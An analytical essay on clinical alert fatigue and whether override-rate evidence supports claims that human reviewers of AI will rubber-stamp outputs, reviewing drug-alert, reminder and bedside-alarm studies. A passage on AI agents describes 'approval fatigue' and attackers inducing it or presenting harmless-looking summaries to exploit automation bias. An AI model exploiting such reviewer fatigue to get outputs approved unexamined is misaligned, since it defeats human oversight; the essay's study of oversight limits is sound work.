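# Clinical alert fatigue as evidence on human oversight of AI

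## Clinical alerts and the argument drawn from them about AI

Clinical decision support is software that compares a clinician's actions with the patient's record and shows a warning or reminder when the two do not fit. It is usually part of the electronic health record. Much of it runs when a clinician places an order. For example, when a doctor enters a prescription, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and allergies and shows an alert if there is a conflict. Clinicians override most of these alerts, meaning they dismiss the warning and go ahead with the original order. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite override rates of 49 to 96 percent. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which clinicians see so many alerts, and so many pointless ones, that they stop paying attention to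 any of them.

This record interests people who write about AI because many plans for using AI safely depend on a person checking its output. The argument is that if trained professionals click past warnings about dangerous drug combinations, someone whose job is to approve AI outputs will soon approve them without reading them.

### From the order to the override

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the ordering system of 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. One of its alerts concerns patients who already take simvastatin for cholesterol when a doctor orders amlodipine for blood pressure. Amlodipine can raise the level of simvastatin in the blood, which increases the risk of muscle damage. This was the most common drug pair in the study's sample of overridden alerts.

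When the doctor enters the order, the software checks the new drug against the patient's active medication list, using about 5,000 interaction rules that a hospital committee has reviewed. Level 1 rules cover life-threatening combinations, and the doctor cannot proceed without stopping the interacting drug. Level 3 rules cover less serious interactions and display a notice without interrupting the order. The combination of amlodipine and simvastatin was at Level 2, which covers interactions likely to cause serious injury. A Level 2 alert shows a recommendation and a link to a longer account of the interaction, and the doctor can either cancel the order or override the alert.

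Overriding an alert takes slightly more than one click. The doctor must pick a reason from a list: will monitor as recommended, will adjust the dose as recommended, the patient has already tolerated the combination, no reasonable alternatives, or "other". Choosing "other" brings up an optional text box, which doctors mostly left empty. The software then gives the option to order follow-up laboratory tests, and the prescription goes through. The log records the override and the coded reason, but not whether the doctor read the recommendation.

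Other hospitals set different requirements for overriding an alert. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at University Hospitals Leuven, in Belgium. A doctor there who wants to override a "very severe" interaction has to type a reason and confirm it with a password. A "severe" interaction opens a window that needs no override, and anything less serious appears in an information bar. The software also searches the seven days before and after each order, so an alert can concern two drugs that the patient never takes together. Switching a patient from one blood thinner to another is enough to trigger such an alert.

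### Reminders and bedside alarms

The amlodipine alert is interruptive, meaning ordering stops until the doctor responds. Leuven's information bar and Boston's Level 3 notices are passive, so a doctor can work all day without acknowledging one.

Reminders are about care that nobody has ordered yet. In the New York clinics that Ancker and colleagues studied, they usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. A reminder might be for a flu vaccine that was due, a cholesterol test for a patient with diabetes, or a type of asthma that the record had to specify to satisfy a federal quality program. Ignoring a reminder leaves something undone, while overriding a drug alert means going ahead with an order despite a warning. Each year, the typical clinician in those clinics received more than 4,000 reminders and roughly 1,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

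A bedside alarm sounds when a monitor registers, say, a heart rate outside set limits. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2019) describes a taxonomy that reserves the word "alarm" for a signal of ongoing danger that needs immediate correction. A drug alert, by contrast, concerns a harm that has not begun and may never occur. Drug alerts mostly reach prescribers, while research on alarms has mostly studied nurses. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), cites a hospital where the monitors at 66 intensive care beds generated more than 2 million signals in one month.

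### What "fatigue" covers

The term "alarm fatigue" came before "alert fatigue". Issitt (2024), in *Alarm Fatigue*, dates the earliest documented study of alarm fatigue to a 1974 report by the Emergency Care Research Institute. "Alert fatigue" is harder to date, though AHRQ notes that people rarely discussed it before electronic health records became widespread. The idea carried over from alarms to alerts largely unchanged. *On the alert*, a paper from a European workshop on ordering systems, connects overrides to the general finding that frequent false alarms desensitize people and teach them to mistrust the signal. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, call the same effect at the bedside "crying wolf".

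The term "alert fatigue" is popular, but sources define it differently. The Dutch researcher van der Sijs, quoted in *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information*, describes a mental state that results from "alerts consuming too much time and mental energy" and that can lead clinicians to override relevant alerts along with irrelevant ones. The AHRQ primer describes a process in which busy workers become desensitized to warnings and then ignore them or respond badly. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, quotes a definition closer to something measurable: "declining clinician responsiveness to a particular type of alert" as exposure to it continues. A clinician could fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others.

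Ancker and colleagues call alert fatigue "poorly defined" and distinguish two mechanisms within it. Cognitive overload means having more information to sort than time or attention allows, so that useful alerts get lost among useless ones. Desensitization means that the same signal has less effect with repeated exposure, even if the clinician has time to spare. A hospital that blames overload should remove uninformative alerts or lighten the workload, while one that blames desensitization should retire old alerts or change how they look so that they seem new. Definitions are also a problem in bedside research, where many of the 32 publications that Michels and colleagues reviewed did not formally define alarm fatigue.

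Discussions of AI also use the terms automation bias and rubber-stamping. Automation bias, a term from research on how people work with automated systems, means relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Clinicians with alert fatigue disregard the machine, whereas those with automation bias go along with it, sometimes against other evidence in front of them. Rubber-stamping means approving an output without examining it well enough to catch an error, whether because of automation bias, boredom, a deadline or something else.

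### How the record enters arguments about AI

Some important rules rely on human review. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, disregard or override their outputs, and guard against automation bias. The Act has been in force since August 2024, with the duties for high-risk systems phased in later. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, describes oversight by qualified staff as a legal obligation. In the United States, how the Food and Drug Administration's nonbinding guidance treats decision support depends partly on whether a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

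Several articles in medical journals criticize reliance on human oversight of AI, though they do not all use the same evidence. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, a two-page commentary in *JAMA*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) start from the premise that people are generally unreliable at staying vigilant, and suggest designs that might help. Vigilance is a broader topic than alert fatigue or automation bias.

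Toro-Tobon and colleagues, in *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026), are more concerned with the burden on clinicians. They imagine an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the output may lead to needless care. Overriding it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient, justifying the missing biopsy and risking liability if the algorithm turns out to be right. Citing workload, liability and opaque software, they argue that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention cannot also catch the errors of complex systems. Their argument does not depend on counts of how often clinicians override alerts.

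*Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), argues that human review of medical AI often collapses into "cursory approvals" because of time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints. AHRQ makes a similar argument in its discussion of clinicians as "AI reviewers", where it lists four psychological hazards: automation complacency, functional fixedness, confirmation bias and automation bias. The list omits alert fatigue, which is a little surprising because AHRQ publishes the primer on it.

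The term "fatigue" has spread outside medicine more widely than the data on clinical alerts. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) discuss AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own and occasionally pause to ask a person's permission. They argue that users approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, and call this "approval fatigue". The paper cites four sources for that claim, none of them a study of clinical alerts: an engineering post by the AI company Anthropic, a paper on attacks against agents, an online encyclopedia of coding patterns, and a study of boredom among people supervising several unmanned vehicles. It discusses automation bias separately, with different citations. It cites Ancker and colleagues' study later, among the proposed remedies, as a precedent for tracking how acceptance rates change when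 reviewers tire. The paper therefore uses alert research to support a way of measuring approval fatigue, not as evidence that it exists.

The same phrase is now used in policy discussions about agents. The AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation on agent security. The reasoning is that users get used to confirmation prompts and begin to approve without scrutiny, so the prompts no longer provide a check. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to induce approval fatigue deliberately, or to present harmless-looking summaries that exploit automation bias. This reasoning uses the word "fatigue" and the idea of habituation from work on clinical alerts, but it does not rely on override rates.

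Texts that do discuss clinical alerts in relation to AI tend to use them to make other points. *Data over dialogue* cites alert fatigue as an example of clinicians giving an algorithm too little weight, which is the reverse of rubber-stamping. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* is closer to the argument. It lists alert fatigue beside automation bias among the human problems of clinical AI, then expresses doubt that clinician oversight alone is enough to manage complex, high-volume outputs, but it gives no override figures with this point.

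*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) quotes the 49 to 96 percent range for alert overrides. It proposes training clinical AI on overrides, treating each as a sign of what the clinician preferred. That plan makes sense only if a fair share of overrides express a judgment rather than fatigue.

*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study of junior doctors in Australian cities, raises the possibility that doctors will give AI-based alerts only superficial thought and accept them automatically, because the alerts would so often be right. As far as the researchers knew, the doctors in the study had used only conventional alerts, so this is conjecture.

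### The argument in three steps

A full statement of the argument from clinical alerts to AI is hard to find in print. Writers tend to give half of it and leave the rest to the reader, so the version below is a reconstruction, put as strongly as the material allows.

The first step of the argument is that clinicians override most alerts, in some studies more than nine in ten. The alerts warn of possible harm, and the clinicians are trained and have a professional duty to their patients.

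The second step of the argument is that clinicians dismiss alerts because repeated exposure has worn down their attention. Most alerts turn out not to matter, so clinicians learn to dismiss them without reading them, and the habit carries over to the few that do matter.

The third step of the argument is that people who review AI outputs are in the same position as clinicians who receive alerts. They too face a long run of items, nearly all of which need no action, and they can clear each one with a click.

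The conclusion drawn from clinical alerts is that people who review AI outputs will come to approve them without examining them, so requiring human review will stop few of the errors it is meant to catch.

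## Reading an override rate

The argument is right that clinicians override most alerts, and several hospitals have override rates above 90 percent. But the argument depends on how many important warnings clinicians miss, which cannot be calculated from an override rate alone.

### The main figures

The familiar range of 49 to 96 percent comes from a review of 17 papers, nine of them with figures on overriding, titled *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006). *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, 2009), a doctoral thesis, reprints the review, and the table there shows that the range covers different kinds of alerts in different settings. The lower end matches allergy alerts at a Boston teaching hospital, where overrides rose from 49 to 73 percent over five years. The upper end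 matches medium-severity interaction alerts in Boston primary care. Some alerts fell outside the range. For example, doctors at one teaching hospital overrode only 27 percent of the most serious overdose alerts.

Others tend to omit these details when they cite the range. A recent review, *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, presents the range as a finding about drug-interaction alerts and credits it to a different research team.

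Two pooled estimates cover drug-interaction alerts alone. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combines 16 studies and puts the rate at 90 percent, with a confidence interval of 85 to 95. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint covering 44 studies, put it at 79.8 percent, with individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7. In the 2024 analysis, I², which estimates how much of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance, was 100 percent. A pooled average of such different systems is a poor guide to the override rate at any particular hospital.

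High override rates are easy to find. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts for inpatients in 2020.

The rate also depends on what counts as an override. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. In earlier work there, they had used software logs and found an override rate of 61.9 percent. Patients' records showed that doctors often dropped an order after an alert and then placed it again. When the team counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, the rate was 92.9 percent. Part of the increase arose because the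 team had deliberately picked alerts that doctors often overrode and the hospital had changed its rule database.

### Two clinicians with the same rate

Suppose a clinician sees 1,000 alerts and 50 of them warrant a changed order. A careful clinician changes those 50 orders, overrides the other 950 alerts, or 95 percent, and misses nothing. An inattentive clinician who heeds 50 alerts at random also overrides 95 percent. But only one alert in 20 is warranted, so this clinician will heed just two or three of the alerts that matter and miss the other 47 or 48.

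In general, let *w* be the share of alerts that are warranted, *h* the rate at which clinicians heed warranted alerts, and *u* the rate at which they heed unwarranted ones. Then:

override rate = 1 − [*w* × *h* + (1 − *w*) × *u*]

In the example, *w* is 0.05. The careful clinician has *h* = 1 and *u* = 0, the inattentive one has *h* = *u* = 0.05, and both have an override rate of 0.95. Patient safety depends mainly on *h*. Calculating *h* from the override rate also requires *w* and *u*, which the software's logs don't contain.

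The override rate is informative by itself only when clinicians heed fewer alerts than are warranted, because they must then be missing some warranted ones. For example, if 20 percent of alerts are warranted and clinicians override 95 percent of them all, they heed at most a quarter of the warranted ones, however well they choose. Whether a 95 percent rate is alarming therefore depends on what share of the alerts are warranted.

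Estimates of how often overrides are justified vary widely. In two early studies that van der Sijs describes, reviewers judged 36.5 and 39 percent of alerts to be false positives. But an alert can be correct about the patient and still not warrant a change, for example when the drug's benefit outweighs its risk. In one of those studies, the reviewers agreed with 95.6 percent of the decisions to override a valid alert.

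Park and colleagues assessed heeded alerts as well as overridden ones, so their study provides a real version of the worked example. They judged 28 of the 382 alerts warranted. Doctors heeded 13 of those 28 (46 percent) and 8 of the 354 unwarranted alerts (about 2 percent). The reviewers could not judge the response in six cases. If the doctors had heeded 21 alerts at random, they would have caught one or two warranted ones, so they were clearly telling the alerts apart, although they still missed more than half of the warranted ones.

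Judging by the logs, though, doctors were about as likely to override a warranted alert as an unwarranted one. Among alerts that the logs classed as overridden, 7 percent were warranted, compared with 7.7 percent among those classed as heeded. The study's judgments are not very firm, however, because agreement between its reviewers was moderate on whether an alert was warranted and only fair on whether the doctor had responded well.

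### Judging overrides against the record

To go beyond counting overrides, most researchers take a sample and judge whether each override was justified. Typically, a group of physicians and pharmacists writes criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and earlier studies. A reviewer, often a pharmacist, applies the criteria to the patient's record. A second reviewer repeats some or all of the work, and the two settle disagreements by discussion or take them to a third person.

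Karen Nanji of Massachusetts General Hospital led two of the larger studies, the first of which, published in 2014, covered outpatients. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts, or 53 percent, and about half of the overrides were appropriate, according to the trade publication HealthExec. That share varied widely by alert type. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, lists 92 percent of allergy overrides in Nanji's outpatient study as appropriate, but only 12 percent of drug-interaction overrides.

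In Nanji's 2018 study of inpatients at a 793-bed teaching hospital, clinicians overrode 73.3 percent of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Reviewers judged 40 percent of the overrides they examined inappropriate, Healthcare Dive reported. Overrides were least often appropriate for alerts suggesting a different drug because of the patient's kidney function, at 2.2 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

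The inpatient figures for drug interaction alerts are enough to set an upper limit on *h*. Poly and colleagues give an override rate of 68.2 percent, with 62 percent of the overrides appropriate. So out of 100 interaction alerts, doctors heeded about 32 and overrode about 68, and about 26 of those overrides were inappropriate by the reviewers' criteria. Even if all 32 heeded alerts were warranted, doctors heeded only 32 of 58 warranted alerts, or 55 percent. If the reviewers were right and their sample was typical, doctors overrode at least 45 percent of the interaction alerts they should have acted on.

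Slight and colleagues judged the doctors more favorably. They found 338 of 496 interaction overrides (68 percent) in the Boston primary care practices appropriate, even though they sampled from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, among whom one would expect careless overriding to be most common.

That 68 percent is hard to reconcile with the 12 percent in Nanji's outpatient study. Both studies cover 2009 to 2011 and report an override rate of 60.2 percent for interaction alerts. The numbers of interaction alerts also match to within rounding, so the two samples almost certainly came from the same pool. Nanji also co-authored the paper by Slight and colleagues and reviewed some of its charts. The more than fivefold difference must come from the samples and criteria.

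The share of overrides judged appropriate depends on the criteria used. Slight and colleagues first screened overrides mainly by drug pair, so combining fluoxetine with sumatriptan, for instance, counted as inappropriate because it risks serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction. They then read the records of the 338 overrides that passed to see whether the doctors had done what they said they would. In 121 of them, the doctor had promised to monitor the patient, but only 43 of the promised checks took place. Across all 338, doctors carried out the intended action in 214. Counting only those 214 as appropriate would have lowered the share judged appropriate from 68 percent to 43 percent.

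At Leuven, the Belgian hospital that requires a password to override its most serious alerts, Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that prescribers overrode 88.2 percent of 38,409 "very severe" interaction alerts. Hospital pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and recommended a change in only 3.2 percent of them. This is a looser standard than a formal chart review, because a pharmacist may let a questionable order stand. Still, the typical override at Leuven is hard to describe as a missed warning.

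Reviewers within the same study usually agree with each other. In their review, Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the share of drug interaction overrides judged appropriate ranges from 0 to 95 percent across the studies they reviewed. Close agreement between two pharmacists mostly means that they applied the same criteria consistently, and another hospital's panel might have written different criteria.

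Even with better criteria, chart reviewers would still be judging whether the decision was right, and a clinician who dismisses an alert unread will often be right by luck. In the worked example, all of the careful clinician's overrides are appropriate, and 95 percent of the inattentive clinician's are too, because nearly all the alerts were unwarranted. A high share of appropriate overrides is therefore weak evidence that clinicians read the alerts. To tell the two clinicians apart, reviewers would also have to examine the alerts that were heeded, which most of these studies did not attempt.

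### Harm after overrides

Few researchers have followed patients to see what happened next. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes.

Wong and colleagues, whose study appears in the review by Poly and colleagues, made one of the most detailed attempts to judge whether overrides were appropriate. In 2016 and 2017, clinicians in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston overrode 88.5 percent of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists assessed 2,448 of the overrides, from categories chosen partly for their frequency and potential for harm, and judged 81.6 percent of these appropriate.

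| Alert type | Override rate | Share of assessed overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% |
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| Age-related (geriatric) | 2.3% | 14.3% |

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were justified. Clinicians overrode the kidney alerts most often, and most of those overrides were justified. About half of them concerned electrolytes such as potassium, and the researchers considered these alerts clinically insignificant. Clinicians almost always accepted the geriatric alerts, but when they did override one, they were usually wrong, although this result is based on only 21 overrides.

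The team then looked for adverse drug events (injuries from the use of a drug) in the 1,636 cases where the patient received the medication. They found 16.5 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. The reviewers who assessed harm did not know how the pharmacists had classified each override, which makes the gap more credible.

But it probably overstates what heeding the alerts would have prevented. Of the 56 events, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. Many were a lengthening of the QT interval, a measure of the heart's electrical recovery, beyond a set threshold, rather than injuries in the ordinary sense. Whether an override was judged appropriate also depended partly on the patient's QT interval before treatment. A patient who started close to the threshold was therefore more likely both to have an override classed as inappropriate and to cross the threshold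 afterwards.

Some of the overridden alerts warned of real danger. One patient, who already had a long QT interval and was taking quetiapine, received trazodone despite an alert about its interaction with ritonavir. The patient had a cardiac arrest and died a few days later. The reviewers classed the event as possibly related to the override.

Earlier studies also found that harm followed a small minority of overrides. Van der Sijs cites three in which adverse events followed between 2.3 and 6 percent of overridden alerts. Of the two that assessed whether the events were preventable, one found preventable events after 0.8 percent of overrides and the other found none. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) found only one study of outcomes for allergy alerts, in which harm after an override was infrequent. Even a small percentage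 can mean many injured patients when a hospital produces tens of thousands of alerts a year.

### Measuring fatigue itself

A rising override rate looks more like evidence of fatigue than a high one does. Légat and colleagues describe a study of two large academic medical centers where the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. But the rate will also rise if the software starts showing more unwarranted alerts. When Brigham and Women's replaced its own record system with a commercial one in 2015, it lost years of adjustments to its alert rules. The number of alerts increased about fivefold, and override rates for some alert types increased significantly, which could have happened even if clinicians were as attentive as before.

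In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews for a standard way of separating these possibilities. Only one review had an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether alert fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

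Some writers make the override rate part of the definition of alert fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, another 2026 review, treats elevated override rates as the behavioral side of alert fatigue. Under that definition, a high override rate cannot be independent evidence that clinicians are fatigued.

Ray and colleagues propose a different measure. A hospital would first establish a baseline for how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts, whether by heeding or overriding them. It would then define alert fatigue as a statistically significant and sustained fall from that baseline, after controlling for other influences on clinicians' responses. The measure is still hypothetical, and they say it needs testing against possible mechanisms such as overload and desensitization. It also assumes that fatigue takes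 time to develop, so clinicians who were already worn down during the baseline period might show no decline. Newton and colleagues (2026) describe alert fatigue as a continuum and want future research to include clinicians' own reports.

If warranted alerts are rare, even a large loss of attention could be hard to detect with the measure Ray and colleagues propose. In the worked example, the careful clinician responds appropriately to all 1,000 alerts, and a clinician who overrides every alert unread still responds appropriately to 950. The same problem arose in the Seoul emergency department, where Park and colleagues judged 92.4 percent of responses appropriate although the doctors had missed 15 of the 28 warranted alerts. A hospital could avoid this by tracking only the responses to warranted alerts, but it would have to review a great many records to find enough warranted alerts.

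## Finding out why clinicians override alerts

The second step of the argument is that clinicians override alerts because repeated exposure has worn down their attention. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two possible explanations for overriding, cognitive overload and desensitization. Baysari and colleagues proposed habit as another in 2017. In their account, after enough repetitions, seeing an alert triggers the click that closes it, and the clinician makes no real decision.

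Clinicians may also discount alerts because they have learned that certain kinds rarely matter, and they often have good reason to. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one interaction alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. Van De Sijpe and colleagues found that one combination of two types of blood thinner accounted for half of the "very severe" alerts they counted at Leuven.

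| Explanation | Clinicians should override more when | Responses should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive overload | alerts come together or the work is complex | alerts or other demands decrease |
| Desensitization | they have seen the same alert for longer | the alert is new or looks new |
| Habit | the alert looks familiar, however busy they are | something disrupts the routine |
| Reasonable discounting | alerts of that kind are usually irrelevant | the alerts become more relevant |

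More than one of these can be true of the same doctor, who might start by discounting an alert for good reason and end up closing it out of habit. The difference affects the few alerts that matter, because a doctor who discounts routine alerts may still stop for one that looks serious, whereas a doctor acting out of habit may not notice it.

### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues tested overload and desensitization using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. The researchers calculated each clinician's acceptance rates and looked for characteristics of the clinician's work that were associated with low rates.

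The typical clinician accepted 19 percent of reminders. In relative terms, acceptance was 30 percent lower for each additional reminder per encounter, and 10 percent lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Workload, measured by patients and encounters per year, had no effect. Ancker and colleagues concluded that the results fit overload from complex work and uninformative alerts, but not from workload itself.

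Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them, but these associations between clinicians don't show that any one clinician's acceptance fell as reminders increased. Clinicians with sicker patients may receive more reminders and also have better reasons to put some of them off. Low acceptance could also lead to more reminders, because a reminder that a clinician ignores is likely to appear again at a later visit. This would raise both the number of reminders and the share that are repeats.

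A lower acceptance rate also doesn't necessarily mean that clinicians act on fewer reminders. Suppose one clinician averages two reminders per visit and accepts 30 percent of them, while another averages three and accepts 21 percent, a rate 30 percent lower. The first accepts 0.60 reminders per visit and the second 0.63. The study's median was 3.2 reminders per encounter, so around the typical load an extra reminder hardly changed the number accepted. One would expect this if clinicians had time to deal with only so many reminders per visit. They would be overloaded in that sense, but they could still be reading the reminders and choosing among them.

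One result went against the overload explanation. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per encounter accepted more reminders. The researchers suspected that this was due to an unmeasured difference between patients, such as the number of drugs each patient took.

The study provides much less evidence about drug alerts, the starting point for the argument about AI. Clinicians accepted under 1 percent of them, and the typical clinician accepted practically none, so acceptance could hardly fall further. The associations with repeats and patient complexity were similar in size to those for reminders but were not statistically significant after adjustment. Nurse practitioners accepted drug alerts about four times as often as physicians, at 0.9 percent against 0.2 percent. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may defer to the software more because they have less training in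 pharmacology. If so, the difference would reflect judgment rather than fatigue.

After clinicians overrode a drug alert, they overrode repeats of it for the same patient 99.9 percent of the time. This could be habit or consistency, since a doctor who has decided that a drug combination is acceptable for a patient usually has no reason to decide again.

Other research on overload is mixed. Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review of drug interaction alerts in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts arriving at the same time. This is better evidence of harm from overload than a low acceptance rate, because reviewers judged these overrides to be wrong. But Ancker and colleagues also cite the 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, which found no relationship across studies between the volume of alerts and the percentage overridden,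 and a later study that found no correlation either.

### Responses over time

To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked monthly acceptance rates among 46 clinicians for six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in patients over 65. The researchers thought it probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the other three showed no clear pattern.

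This is fairly weak evidence against desensitization. Six reminders is a small sample, and the clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year. If they had become desensitized to reminders in general, a new one might have had a low acceptance rate from its first day and shown no decline.

*Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) found that 178 physicians responded to a smaller share of alerts over time. The alerts flagged patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. According to the trade publication Health Data Management, the response rate started at about 50 percent, fell by 2.7 percent every two weeks and was 35 percent after 36 weeks. Referrals to the trial fell faster, from about 33 percent to 9 percent.

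Desensitization would explain the decline, but so might a shrinking supply of suitable patients. A physician who has already referred the willing patients, and heard the others refuse, has less reason to respond when the alert appears again. Embi and Leonard chose at random which physicians would receive the alerts, but that doesn't rule out this second explanation, because they measured the decline by comparing the same physicians at different times. Even at the end of the study, physicians were responding to about a third of the alerts.

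Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) provide stronger evidence of fatigue in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*. They studied a passive alert at the University of California, Los Angeles, that appeared when a patient's questionnaire indicated at least mild depression. Physicians could use it to add a diagnosis, open clinical guidance or record what they had done, for instance that the patient was already in treatment. The study covered 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months.

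For more than a year, physicians responded to 50 to 60 percent of the depression alerts. In June 2019, the average number of other alerts at the same visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses to the depression alert declined gradually over many months. After adjustment for differences between physicians and patients, physicians who had seen more than 720 non-drug alerts in the previous 90 days responded about 20 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who had seen fewer than 125. Physicians who had seen between 125 and 333 responded slightly more often than those who had seen the fewest, so the response rate did not fall steadily as the number of alerts rose.

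The team repeated the analysis, removing fixed differences between physicians, and got similar results. This suggests that the same physician responded less after a period of heavy exposure, which addresses the main weakness of the New York study.

The physicians do not seem to have tired of the depression alert itself. The median physician saw it only 72 times during the study, and responses held steady until other alerts multiplied. This is close to the evidence needed for the second step of the argument, because physicians responded less to a relevant alert as the number of other alerts grew.

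The study still has limits as evidence of lost attention. Alert exposure rose over time, so other changes in the clinics could have contributed to the decline in responses, although the decline began before a major software upgrade in November 2019 and the pandemic shutdown in March 2020. A physician could also treat a patient's depression without clicking anything in the alert. And physicians still distinguished between patients. The odds of a response rose by about 5 percent with each additional point on the depression score, and were lower when the patient's record already listed depression.

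### Quick dismissals and clinicians' own accounts

Software can log how long an alert stays open, but timing alone cannot distinguish habit from reasonable discounting, because both lead to quick dismissals. A clinician who closes an alert within a second or two has not had time to read an unfamiliar warning, but may have recognized a familiar one.

Interviews help to show what goes on in those seconds. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Many said they recognized alerts by their titles, colors or layout, and often did not feel fatigued by those alerts. One said, "it's an ECG one, cancel, it's an ACD one, cancel", referring to reminders about heart tracings and advance care directives. Another remembered reading an alert properly the first time, but after that knew only that it was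 "not relevant", and would have forgotten by the next day which drugs it named. Recognizing the type of alert saves time, but it will not help a doctor notice that today's alert concerns a different and more dangerous pair of drugs.

The interviews contain evidence for all four explanations. Some doctors found alerts tiring because they took so much effort to interpret, which fits overload. Others became "complacent" as their early anxiety about alerts wore off, which desensitization would predict. Several described clicking automatically. Some had broken that habit after changing roles or making an error, but it came back. More senior participants reported less fatigue than when they were junior, because they could judge an alert with less effort.

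Wang and colleagues (2022) also found that habit was associated with dismissing alerts among physicians of every rank, and that the effect reinforced itself. By contrast, in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians at a Boston hospital judged alerts by their usefulness. One could not recall ever catching a new case of sepsis because of the sepsis alert, while another would tolerate false positives for more serious dangers. Such accounts help describe what overriding feels like, but clinicians cannot report alerts they never noticed.

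### Response times at the bedside

Bedside alarms allow a more direct test, because researchers can time a nurse's response. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (Bonafide et al., 2015) filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 patients at a children's hospital. For each patient, the study counted the alarms in the previous two hours that had required no action, then timed the nurse's response to the next potentially critical alarm that sounded while no clinician was in the room. Only 12.9 percent of the alarms for clinical conditions in intensive care, and 1 percent of those on the general ward, required action.

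Nurses responded more slowly after more nonactionable alarms. In intensive care, the modeled response time was 2.8 minutes after fewer than 30 of these alarms, 5.3 minutes after 30 to 79, and 8.5 minutes after 80 or more. On the ward, the corresponding times were 7.7, 11.5 and 15.6 minutes. But the median ward response was slightly faster after 80 or more alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes). The increase in modeled ward times came from the slowest responses. After 80 or more alarms, a quarter of ward responses took nearly an hour or longer.

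The sample was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or the patient's condition, so a nurse might have been slow to respond because of other work. The earlier alarms also came from the same patient. A nurse who has watched a loose sensor set off 50 false alarms has learned that this patient's monitor is unreliable, and discounting the next alarm could be reasonable even if it is sometimes dangerous.

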